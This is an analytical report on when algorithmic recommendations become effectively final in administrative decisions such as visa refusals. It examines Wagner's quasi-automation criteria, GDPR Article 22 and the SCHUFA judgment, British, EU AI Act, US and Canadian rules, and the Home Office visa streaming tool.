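# De facto automation in administrative decisions: when algorithmic recommendations become effectively final

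## What does it mean for a recommendation to be final in practice?

De facto automation occurs when a public official formally decides a case but software output determines the result. Visa offices, asylum authorities, benefit agencies and police forces use software to sort cases, score people or propose outcomes, and an official must usually still act before anything happens to the person. How much say the official has matters legally because some protections against automated decisions apply only when no person has a meaningful say. It also matters to anyone who wants to challenge a result and needs to know where it came from.

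In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for a visa to visit her sister for three weeks. She submits bank statements, a letter from her employer and proof that she returned on time from an earlier trip. Before anyone opens the file, software compares her details with those of past applicants and marks her "high risk", meaning that she is more likely than most applicants to overstay. An officer sees the mark, reads the file for about four minutes, notices a large recent deposit in her account and refuses the visa. The refusal letter includes a standard paragraph about doubts that she intends to leave, but doesn't mention the software. This leaves open whether the officer or the software made the decision.

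The refusal is an administrative decision, a public authority's ruling on one person's legal position. The officer has discretion, meaning the law lets them choose between outcomes after weighing the facts. The high-risk mark doesn't contain the word "refuse", but it is a recommendation because it points towards an outcome, as a score, a flag or a proposed action would. The officer is a human in the loop, since no refusal goes out until they act.

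### Why authorities want the software and the law wants the official

The most obvious reason for buying such tools is the volume of applications. By 31 March 2023 the United Kingdom had received more than 7.2 million applications to its EU Settlement Scheme, through which European residents applied to stay after Brexit. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, a study of migration and asylum, describes how the administration turned to software that graded applications and assigned them to caseworkers by skill and experience. Authorities also hope for consistency, since two officers may read one bank statement differently while a program applies the same criteria to every file, though those criteria may be wrong. Cost is another reason. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, a chapter on automated administration in that country, add that technology lets civil servants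 concentrate on atypical cases and on work that needs judgment and empathy.

The same two authors explain that full automation suits routine tax assessments but not police law, because a measure that severely restricts someone's freedom calls for a specific analysis of the situation. The aim is fairness in the individual case, which German lawyers call *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*. In the visa file, such an analysis should catch facts like the earlier trip, but a model that compares groups of applicants may give that trip almost no weight.

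Accountability and dignity are further reasons to have a human make the decision. Palmiotto traces the European restrictions on automated decisions to a fear that full automation harms human dignity and lets decision-makers abdicate responsibility. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) argues that, even though chatbots can simulate reasoning, in many cases a human reasoner should state the grounds of a decision in answer to the applicant's arguments. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, cites the American case *Morgan v. United States* for the principle that whoever hears a case must also decide it. The reviewer argues that people who stand to lose their benefits or their liberty should be able to plead with someone who can understand what the loss would be like.

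These purposes require different things of the official. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list error correction, justification, dignity and accountability among the roles that a person may serve in an automated process. If the high-risk mark alone settled the woman's case, then the officer corrected nothing, nobody heard her, and the standard paragraph justifies the refusal with reasons that did not produce it. Accountability remains only in the sense that there is an official to blame.

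### Changing the output, and changing the file

Whether the mark was final in practice is a counterfactual question. It depends on whether the woman would have received the visa if the software had marked her low risk instead of high risk, with the same papers, the same officer and the same four minutes. The output made the difference if she would have, but not if the officer would have refused her anyway because of the deposit.

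A reversal in one file is not quite enough to show that the software's mark was final. A conscientious officer who finds the papers finely balanced may treat the mark as one more piece of information and let it decide the case, which is a proper use of advice. That officer would still respond to the rest of the file. If the mark stayed at high risk but the file improved, with a second punctual return and a contract that explained the deposit, the officer would at some point grant the visa anyway. The mark was final in practice if a different mark would have changed the officer's decision and no realistic improvement in the papers would have done so.

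Agreement is harder to classify from outside. An officer may study the deposit, find the employer's letter unconvincing and decide to refuse before looking at the mark. A competent officer and an accurate tool will agree on most files even if neither depends on the other. Refusals that all match the software's marks could therefore come from officers who judged independently or from officers who just followed the marks, and telling which happened requires measurement over many cases.

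Full automation is easier to recognise, because no official acts on the case. Under the rules of ETIAS, the European Union's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who do not need a visa, the system issues an authorisation automatically when its checks produce no hit. If there is a hit, a person at a national office decides. Norway's immigration directorate has automated only approvals of family immigration and citizenship applications, and caseworkers assess the rest. Palmiotto finds that all fully automated decisions in migration and asylum are favourable. The question of de facto automation therefore arises mainly with refusals, which a person signs.

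That signature satisfies a well-known idea of human control, the human in the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A mandatory sign-off counts, however routine it is. The visa officer therefore meets the definition, since no application can be refused without the officer's click, but the software's mark can still determine which applicants are refused. Baum and Laux accept that a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without genuine judgment, is in the loop but provides no oversight.

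Finality also comes in degrees. The same officer may follow the mark in ordinary files but overrule it when something glaring turns up. Finality can also depend on what the program recommends. Suppose the visa office lets officers refuse anyone with a standard paragraph, but requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval to grant a visa to someone marked high-risk. The high-risk mark is then nearly final, but the low-risk mark is not, even though both come from the same program.

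Engineers have long graded automation in levels. On the scale that Baum and Laux discuss, the computer at level five carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto it. Baum and Laux object that the scale hides a difference in kind between an approval and a veto. They are right about the structure, but the two can have the same effect in practice, because an officer who approves everything and a supervisor who never uses the veto let the same decisions through. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) reaches a similar view by considering the people affected, in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a report for the Council of Europe. He writes that many risks of discrimination are alike in fully and partly automated decisions, because officials may follow a computer's advice blindly or rely on it to reduce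 their own responsibility.

### Wagner's quasi-automation

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for the inclusion of a person as a basic rubber stamp in an otherwise completely automated decision-making system. His examples are the driver of a partly self-driving car, the moderator who has seconds to judge a flagged post, and the police officer who searches passengers at a border.

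The border case is the closest to administrative practice. Software analyses passenger name records, the booking data that airlines hold, along with other data such as social media, and estimates how likely each traveller is to belong to some group of criminals. Officers choose the probability above which they will check someone. In theory they may ignore any individual hit, but Wagner argues that in practice they will not, which makes the decision to search "de facto automated". One reason is that they have little time. He cites a figure from Frontex, the EU border agency, that a guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and doubts that officers have much longer to assess a hit. Another reason is that police forces use the searches to calibrate the system. Even a search that finds nothing helps to test the model, so an officer who skips one because the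 traveller looks harmless spoils the test. Some officers can help to adjust the software afterwards, but this doesn't help the traveller they have already searched.

Wagner bases his account of the officers on conversations with people who know the field and on reasoning about incentives. He does not report how often officers disregarded a hit, so the case explains how de facto automation could come about at a border but not how common it is.

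From these examples he derives seven criteria for telling a real decision-maker from a nominal one. Applying them to the visa officer leads to questions that an outsider could investigate.

| Wagner's criterion | Sign of quasi-automation | Question about the visa file |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The person has little time for the task | Do four minutes allow the officer to read every document? |
| Qualification | The person lacks the skills for the task | Can the officer interpret foreign bank statements? |
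| Liability | The person bears heavy legal blame if the system fails | Does the officer answer personally for mistakes? |
| Support | The person gets little help with demanding work | Can the officer hand over or discuss a hard case? |
| Adaption | The person must adapt to the system | Must the officer choose reasons from a fixed menu? |
| Information | The person cannot see everything relevant | Can the officer see why the software raised the mark? |
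| Agency | The person lacks authority to change the result, or rarely uses it | How often do officers grant visas to high-risk applicants? |

Wagner's liability criterion reflects his view that an organisation may keep a person in the process to take the blame when the automated part fails. He identifies this arrangement by the person having a good deal of responsibility but very little control. The criterion is counterintuitive because one might expect heavy responsibility to come with real power.

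Agency is the criterion closest to the counterfactual, and the easiest to misread. Wagner holds that a person who only very rarely disagrees with the machine very probably has too little agency, but an officer who thinks through every file would also rarely disagree with an accurate tool. Rare disagreement is therefore a good reason to look at the other six criteria before drawing a conclusion. Those six are matters of degree, with no threshold at which a decision becomes quasi-automated, and an officer with an hour per file and excellent training might still follow every mark. They are useful because they describe working conditions, which an auditor can inspect, whereas nobody can repeat the same four-minute review of a decided file with the mark reversed.

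### Before, at and beneath the decision

The visa officer saw the mark on the screen while deciding, but software can also determine the result at other stages of the process. Palmiotto classifies migration authorities' tools by what they automate and why, and her examples help distinguish three stages where this can happen.

Software can influence a decision by sorting applications before an officer considers them. Between 2015 and 2020 the British Home Office used a "streaming tool" that placed visa applicants in three risk levels, based partly on nationality, and officers scrutinised applicants in some levels more than others. The Home Office defended the tool as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Even if that is literally true, the tool can still have great influence, because the amount of scrutiny affects what an officer finds. The relevant counterfactual is whether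 the same application would have succeeded if the software had sent it to a lighter check. Some sorting also triggers an investigation, which Palmiotto calls automated suspicion. Her example is a Home Office system for detecting sham marriages, in which a high-risk result could lead to interviews, house visits and a delay of up to seventy days before the couple could marry.

Some software recommends a decision to a caseworker. A current example is Avola, a tool for benefit decisions. According to the authority's public register of algorithms, Avola decides nothing automatically and caseworkers have the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance" because caseworkers may feel compelled to accept output that they and their managers regard as objective. The paper describes how a caseworker could approve a mistaken recommendation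 and an eligible person could lose benefits, but it does not document caseworkers doing so. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer see the same danger in German administration, where decision support is already widespread. They warn that civil servants may stop exercising the discretion that the law gives them.

Software can shape a decision by producing the evidence for it. Germany's asylum authority uses a program that analyses a recording of an applicant's speech and estimates the dialect, such as 60 per cent Levantine Arabic and 20 per cent Gulf Arabic. The result goes into the case file as a PDF. In Canada, the Refugee Protection Division withdrew refugee status from two sisters, Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh, after concluding that they were Kenyan and not Somali. The main evidence against them was a photo comparison from facial recognition software. An official in such a case may weigh the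 whole file carefully and override nothing, because the software has supplied a fact on which the outcome depends but has not proposed an outcome. Baum and Laux ask whether a person working with such software could in principle have formed the same judgment by independent means. An official who speaks no Arabic could commission a linguist, but without one cannot tell a good dialect estimate from a bad one.

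One output can occupy all of these positions. Palmiotto notes that authorities can use an automated risk assessment to prove a threat to public security, which is a ground for refusing a visa, so a score first used to sort files may end up among the reasons for a refusal. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, an article on European data protection law, examines the difficulties that arise when a process combines manual and automated stages, each of which may affect people differently. Such a difficulty arises in the woman's case if we suppose that the visa office examines recent deposits only in files marked high-risk. The officer who refused her because of the deposit then had their own reason, and would have stood by it even if someone had changed the mark at the last moment. But nobody would have looked at the deposit if her file had been marked low-risk from the start.

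## When does the law treat a decision as automated?

The main European rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It generally bars organisations from deciding about a person "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Because of the word "solely", whether the rule applies depends on what the human in the process contributed. Article 22 does not cover the woman's visa refusal if the officer made a real contribution to it. If the officer only passed on the software's high-risk mark, the refusal is unlawful unless an exception applies.

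Britain, the United States, Canada and the EU's newer AI Act use other tests, and the same visa decision can count as automated under some of them but not others.

### The elements of Article 22

The GDPR does not define a "decision". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, gave the word a broad meaning in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers call the SCHUFA judgment after the credit agency involved. Besides an authority's formal ruling, other acts that significantly affect a person can count as decisions, including the calculation of a score.

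The decision must have a legal effect or a similarly significant one. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised 2018), written jointly by the EU's data protection regulators, list refused admission to a country and denial of citizenship as legal effects, so a visa refusal easily meets this condition. Steps short of a ruling are harder to classify. For example, the Home Office's sham-marriage system can delay a wedding. Even if that delay is not a legal effect, it could be a similarly significant one, because the guidelines include serious effects on a person's circumstances or choices.

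Article 22 of the GDPR covers favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones. An automatic grant of citizenship affects someone's legal status as much as a refusal does, so Norway, which applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area, needs a legal basis for its automated approvals too.

Three exceptions allow an organisation to decide by machine alone: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises the decision. Public authorities mostly depend on the third, since a visa applicant, for example, has no contract with the visa office and can hardly refuse consent freely. The authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, which according to the CJEU include sound statistical methods, measures against error and discrimination, and at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and challenge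 the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin and biometric data used to identify a person. A fully automated decision based on facial recognition would need either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

Under the right to human intervention, the Working Party expects a reviewer with the authority and capability to change the decision, who thoroughly assesses all the relevant data, including anything new that the person supplies. Oddly, the woman in the visa case can demand such a review under Article 22 only if the law treats her refusal as automated. If the officer's four minutes count as human involvement, she has to rely on ordinary appeals and the general rules on personal data.

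### What the human has to do

The Working Party treats a decision as solely automated under Article 22 when someone routinely applies the software's profiles and has no real influence on the outcome. Otherwise, organisations could avoid the article by having an official click to approve each decision. To count as human involvement, oversight must be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Organisations should also record how much a person contributes, and at what stage, in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing.

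By contrast, the guidelines do not treat a decision as solely automated when a program produces what is in effect a recommendation and a person reviews it, takes other factors into account and then decides. The visa officer, who read the file and found the deposit, seems to fit this description. But the test also requires the person to consider all the relevant data, and an officer who spent four minutes on the file may have missed the earlier trip or been unable to interpret a foreign bank statement. The guidelines do not specify how serious such a failing must be before the involvement is no longer meaningful. They also set no minimum time, so time matters only indirectly, because nobody can consider a full file in seconds. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which invited comments on this question, accepted that the meaning of the phrase was not fully settled.

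Police and prosecutors work under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. Its Article 11 also uses the phrase "solely on automated processing", but covers only decisions that have an adverse legal effect or another significant effect. It has no exceptions for contracts or consent, so only legislation can authorise an automated decision. The only safeguard it specifically requires is the right to human intervention. It also forbids profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data. The purpose of the work determines which law applies. A visa office deciding an application works under the GDPR, while police who analyse airline bookings to find criminals work under the directive.

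### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a private German company that scores people's creditworthiness, gave a lender negative information about a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, and the lender then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held about her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

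SCHUFA argued, much as the Home Office did about its streaming tool, that its software only supplies an input and somebody else decides. The CJEU rejected this argument. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is insufficient. The CJEU therefore treated the score as playing "a determining role", and held that calculating it is itself a decision under Article 22 where the lender "draws strongly" on the result. All sides agreed that the calculation was profiling, and the CJEU took this to satisfy the requirement of solely automated processing.

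This changes the human's role in the analysis. Under the guidelines, a regulator examines what the person who took the final decision contributed to it. In SCHUFA, the score itself is the decision, and no person takes part in calculating it. The bank employee's actions matter only as evidence of how strongly the bank relies on the score. If low scores nearly always lead to refusal, the score remains within Article 22 even when the employee has full authority and access to the whole file.

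The CJEU also pointed out that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA knows how it produced the score, but would not have to explain it, because it would not have decided anything. The bank might have to explain its refusal, but generally does not know how the score was produced. OQ would then be unable to get an explanation of the score from either company, and companies could get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them. Under the judgment, scoring of this kind is forbidden unless one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts that German law provided one, since it regulated the use of such scores but not their creation.

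The judgment's meaning for public bodies is less clear, because they often run the software and take the decision themselves. A visa office that does both holds all the information, so the gap in protection largely disappears. The rest of the reasoning, about the breadth of the word "decision" and strong reliance on a score, does not depend on two organisations being involved. Austria's highest administrative court has since applied the judgment to a public employment service's own scoring of jobseekers.

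"Strongly" is also undefined. Suppose officers refuse 60 per cent of applicants marked high-risk and 5 per cent of the rest. The mark matters, but 60 per cent is not "almost all cases", so a triage tool could fall outside the judgment even if many of those refused would have received a visa after a lighter check.

A high rate of refusal is ambiguous too, since agreement with a tool does not prove reliance on it. The CJEU took the rate from the Wiesbaden court and did not examine whether banks would have refused the same customers without the score. An authority whose officers judge independently could argue that they do not draw on the score at all, however often they agree with it, but it would need more evidence than a list of matching outcomes.

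### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. One change would let a company call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would matter more to banks than to visa offices, which rely on legislation rather than contracts. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also objected to what it saw as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

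Member states' governments were less keen on the changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where those governments negotiate, appeared to drop them. The Council agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). It must now negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments by the count of the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Until the two agree, the existing Article 22 stays in force.

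### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after Brexit, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. According to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

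The legal consequence has changed more than the definition. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data. A British visa office has less reason than a French one to claim that its officers make the decisions, because admitting that a decision is automated brings these duties but, in most cases, no ban. But the applicant loses the presumption that a person will decide her case.

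The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles in March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists a visa refusal among decisions with a legal effect and gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. The person should review the decision when the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should also be trained well enough to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and consider the data and factors behind the decision. These criteria apply to every decision, so spot-checking a sample is not enough. The review must come before the decision takes effect, and designing the system or entering data does not count as meaningful involvement.

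The training criterion goes further than the 2018 European guidelines. A visa officer who can interpret bank statements but does not know why the software marked an applicant high-risk could meet the European wording but not the British one. The ICO also applies its test to sorting. *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital system that predicts how urgent each patient's case is and triages patients accordingly. If nobody is meaningfully involved, the ICO counts this as automated decision-making, even though doctors will treat the patients later. The same reasoning could cover a visa office's streaming tool if the choice of route itself has a significant effect.

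None of this is settled yet. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the guidance as a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code of practice. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected a final version later in 2026. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. With Parliament's approval, the Secretary of State can also make regulations declaring that a described type of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could therefore decide that a visa officer's sign-off counts, even if the ICO's criteria suggest otherwise.

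British police have a parallel set of rules in the *Data Protection Act 2018*, and these rules cover only decisions with adverse effects. A force may withhold the safeguards, including notice of the decision, for reasons such as public security or the prevention of crime. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person may not know about either the decision or the review.

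### Material influence under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems, which it classifies before any individual decision is made. It lists uses that it treats as "high-risk", a label for the software that is unrelated to the mark on the woman's file. The list includes tools that assess the migration or security risk a traveller poses and tools that help authorities examine applications for visas, asylum or residence permits. Suppliers and users of high-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight.

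Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision-making. The system must also do one of four things: carry out a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or do a preparatory task for an assessment. The supplier makes this judgement and must document it before selling the system.

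The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The visa software predicts each applicant's behaviour from her personal data, which is profiling, so it stays high-risk even if every officer ignores it, and no one has to work out what an officer did in four minutes. The "preparatory task" description is more troubling for tools that do not profile. A program that translates an asylum seeker's documents prepares for an assessment that a person will make, but if it mistranslates a date, the official may reject the whole account as inconsistent. The supplier would still have to argue that the program does not materially influence outcomes, and it is hard to see how anyone could know this before it is in use.

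These duties do not bind migration authorities yet. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reported that on 13 May 2026 member states confirmed a deal to amend the Act. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the listed uses, including migration, and the later one to AI built into regulated products. For AI components of the EU's large migration databases, the Act as adopted in 2024 gave authorities until the end of 2030.

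### Principal basis in the United States, assistance in Canada

The United States has no general federal statute like Article 22. Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. The word "a" suggests that a decision can have more than one principal basis. Some uses are presumed to be high-impact, but an agency can rebut the presumption in writing.

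*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), guidance from the director of the federal personnel office, interprets the phrase in detail. Kupor calls the test "functional, not formal" and asks what in fact justifies a decision. If officials approve AI output without independently reviewing the record, the use is high-impact despite the nominal review. It generally isn't high-impact if an official reviews the whole file, would reach the same result from the source documents, and records reasons that refer to them. Kupor is especially wary of adverse decisions in which the official's reasons merely restate the AI's. The guidance covers only hiring, so it does not bind an immigration agency. It also encourages agencies to adopt AI and gives way to M-25-21 if the two conflict.

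Kupor's test is close to changing the software's output and seeing whether the result changes, but it concerns what justifies a decision rather than what caused it. If officers look at recent deposits only in files marked high-risk, the mark led to the woman's refusal. But the deposit is in the source documents and may justify the refusal without any reference to the mark. An agency could then truthfully record that the software was not a principal basis.

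Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has bound most federal departments since 2019, largely avoids the problem by covering any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". It applies even if a department can show that its officers disagree with the software. The department must assess the system's likely impact and place it on one of four levels, with duties that grow with the consequences for the people affected. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. Even a modest aid to an official needs an assessment, although the requirements at the lowest level are light. The directive is internal government policy, which Parliament did not enact and the government can amend.

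The visa file gives different results under these tests if we imagine the same office under each country's rules.

| Rule | What brings a tool or decision within it | The visa file |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, under the 2018 guidelines | Nobody with authority and competence has a real influence on the decision | Probably outside, since the officer read the file and relied on the deposit |
| GDPR Article 22, under SCHUFA | The decision-maker draws strongly on an automated score | Inside if high-risk marks lead to refusal in almost all cases |
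| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | A solely automated decision in police work has an adverse legal effect or another significant effect | Outside, since the visa office is not doing police work |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | No meaningful human involvement, taking account of profiling | Uncertain, especially if the officer does not understand the mark |
| EU AI Act, Article 6 | A listed use, unless the system has no material influence and does no profiling | Inside whatever the officer did, because the software profiles applicants |
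| US memorandum M-25-21 | The output is a principal basis for the decision | Probably outside if the deposit justifies the refusal by itself |
| Canadian directive | The system assists or replaces an official's judgment | Inside |

The authority or its supplier usually applies the test first. A court or regulator may review the classification years later or not at all, so the outcome depends heavily on how generously the authority interprets the test for its own tools.

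### How Homeland Security classified its tools

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), like other agencies, publishes an inventory of its AI uses. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 83 uses at Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and 51 at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) in the 2025 inventory, together more than half of the department's total. DHS classed 35 of its law enforcement uses as high-impact. It labeled others "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", and FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that the department appeared to use this status heavily.

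A tool with that status is not subject to the memorandum's extra safeguards. These include an impact assessment, staff training, a chance to appeal and a way for the public to comment, according to *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026). Froude, a research analyst at the legal organisation Democracy Forward, writes that the department justifies its classifications by arguing that a person always reviews the output before acting.

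DHS used this argument before the current memorandum existed. Just Security reported that under the previous rules the department classed some tools as not affecting rights because a human reviewed their output, even though the information might be used in an investigation or prosecution. The phrase "principal basis" also appeared earlier, in the Biden administration's memorandum M-24-10, as the Federation of American Scientists notes.

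Froude's main example is a surveillance tower on the border. Its software scans camera images for moving objects, assesses whether each is likely to be a person and alerts border agents. The department does not treat the tower as high-impact because, it says, the AI "merely alerts" agents when something it has learned to detect comes into view. On this view, agents still decide what to do about an alert. Froude answers that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go, and even an encounter with those officers can seriously affect a migrant's rights.

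On the towers, Froude has the better argument. M-25-21 covers actions as well as decisions, and sending agents to a place is an action. Once there, agents can see who is present and decide independently whether to make an arrest, but the alert may be the only reason to send them. Kupor's functional test, although written for hiring, would lead to the same conclusion. Froude's more general argument, that nobody can act independently of an output once they have seen it because they cannot unsee it, is weaker. If that were enough, every output an official reads would be a principal basis, and "principal basis" would cover almost as much as Canada's "assists". Her argument may be a good reason to change the rule, but it is hard to defend as a reading of the existing one.

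ICE's app ELITE, short for Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting, is a closer case. According to DHS AI Explorer's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, a page from a searchable copy of the inventory, its AI extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants so that officers can build leads. The department presumed it high-impact and then determined that it was not. If the relevant output is an address, independent review is realistic, because an officer can check the address against the warrant in seconds. But Froude cites press reports that agents use the app to map potential deportation targets in an area. If the relevant output is the map, checking one address does little to show why officers went to that neighbourhood. The classification depends on which output and which decision the department has in mind. In its British guidance, the ICO similarly warns that misidentifying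 the decision makes it easier to misjudge whether a human was meaningfully involved.

The department has also changed classifications after publishing them. FedScoop found that, in an updated inventory, the department moved a CBP tool called Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity from high-impact to "determined not" high-impact. CBP gave no justification and erased its earlier risk-management entries, although M-25-21 generally requires agencies to publish a summary of each such determination with its reasons.

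## How can sorting applications shape their outcome?

A tool that only sorts applications gives officers no recommendation to follow or override, but it can still affect whether an application succeeds. The route a file takes determines how closely an officer examines it, how much time the officer has and what the officer expects to find. The Home Office defended its visa streaming tool much as Homeland Security defends its alerts, by saying that the software only directed files and officers made the decisions.

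Sorting can change the result of an application even when no officer defers to a score. An officer who knows why an applicant's file is in the high-risk queue may read an innocent deposit as suspicious. Some queues lead to an interview or a home visit that other applicants never face. Closer scrutiny can also help an applicant, since a call to her employer might explain the deposit.

### The British streaming tool

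The best evidence on sorting comes from Britain, where the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI) has repeatedly examined how the Home Office handles visas. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) describes the streaming tool as a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions that ended in a colour. Green meant low risk, amber meant that the evidence was limited or evenly balanced, and red meant that the applicant's circumstances made refusal more likely. The definition of red therefore already referred to the outcome.

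The tool later became a scoring system in which the total points determined the colour. According to *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020), it gave points for nationality, for a year's data on immigration abuses by similar applicants, and for details such as age, occupation, sponsor, travel history and reason for travel.

The colour also determined how many files an officer should decide in a day. The figures below are for visit visas at the Croydon office in January and February 2017. The times per file are estimates based on Bolt's calculation that 137 decisions in a standard working day leave just over three minutes for each.

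| Colour | Applications | Refused | Daily benchmark per officer | Time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.64% | 75 | About 6 minutes |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.92% | 35 | About 12 minutes |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.41% | 25 | About 17 minutes |

Amber and red files also received more "enrichment", the Home Office's word for extra checks such as verifying documents, telephoning employers and interviewing sponsors. Small changes to the software could affect the sorting. Croydon staff recalled that when someone temporarily deleted a single question, some applications that would normally have been rated green were rated amber and needed more work. Those applicants therefore faced closer scrutiny, but Bolt does not report whether any were refused a visa as a result.

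Officers refused red applications about 14 times as often as green ones, but the refusal rates alone can't show how much of this gap, if any, the colour caused. A tool that uses travel history and records of past abuse should pick out weaker applications, so part of the gap probably reflects real differences between applicants. Another part may come from the extra checks on red applications, which can reveal a false bank statement that an officer would have missed in a green file. In that case, the red rating led to the refusal, even if the refusal was correct. Officers' expectations may account for some of the rest.

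A red rating did not settle the result, since nearly half of the red applicants received visas. Among applications to settle in Britain, red ones even did better than amber ones, with Croydon granting 72.22 per cent of the red and 62.5 per cent of the amber. Bolt gives no totals for these, and the percentages would fit counts as small as 13 out of 18 and 5 out of 8, so the reversal may mean little.

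The inspectors had more doubts about how officers handled green applications than red ones. In 2019 Croydon was granting 99.5 per cent of green visit applications from Africa and 55 per cent of red ones. Bolt watched an officer examine the evidence in two linked red applications and grant both, and he was confident that officers did not refuse red files automatically. He was less sure that they assessed every green file on its merits, because they had daily targets and there were too few managers to check their work.

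The records from the earlier inspection give grounds for that doubt. In 13 Croydon cases, officers had justified a grant with almost the same paragraph, which included the words "Streamed Green" and nothing specific to the applicant. In an amber case, a similar paragraph recorded extra checks that nobody had carried out. Officers also had guidance not to keep documents when they granted a green application, so a later reviewer often had little to test the decision against.

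De facto automation was therefore most plausible in approvals. An officer who spends six minutes on a file and approves nearly all similar ones may add little to what the software has already determined. Successful applicants have no reason to complain about this, but people with similar papers and a different nationality may have faced the longer examination.

### Rules that favoured the colour

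The Home Office's claim that the tool only allocated applications is hard to reconcile with its rules on managers' approval. By the time of the 2020 report, an officer needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one without extra checks or adverse information. These rules did not require approval to refuse a red application or grant a green one. According to the guidance, "Green cases should normally fall to be issued".

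Each approval rule has a reasonable purpose. One guards against risky grants, and the other protects low-risk applicants from careless refusals. But together they made it easier to agree with the colour than to disagree, so the colour did more than allocate work. In the first two months of 2017, officers in Croydon made more than 3,600 visit visa decisions that went against the colour, and the office had only five managers to check them. Because checks concentrated on these decisions, a wrong decision that matched the colour was less likely to be found.

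In 2017 Bolt warned that streaming could become "a de facto decision-making tool". He was concerned about confirmation bias, here the tendency to look for evidence that supports the rating and give too little weight to evidence against it. Staff told the inspectors that the rating was only a guide, but when inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them. The Home Office accepted three of the report's five recommendations in full and two in part, but its visa directorate strongly rejected the suggestion that the tool was deciding cases.

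### How past refusals could raise future scores

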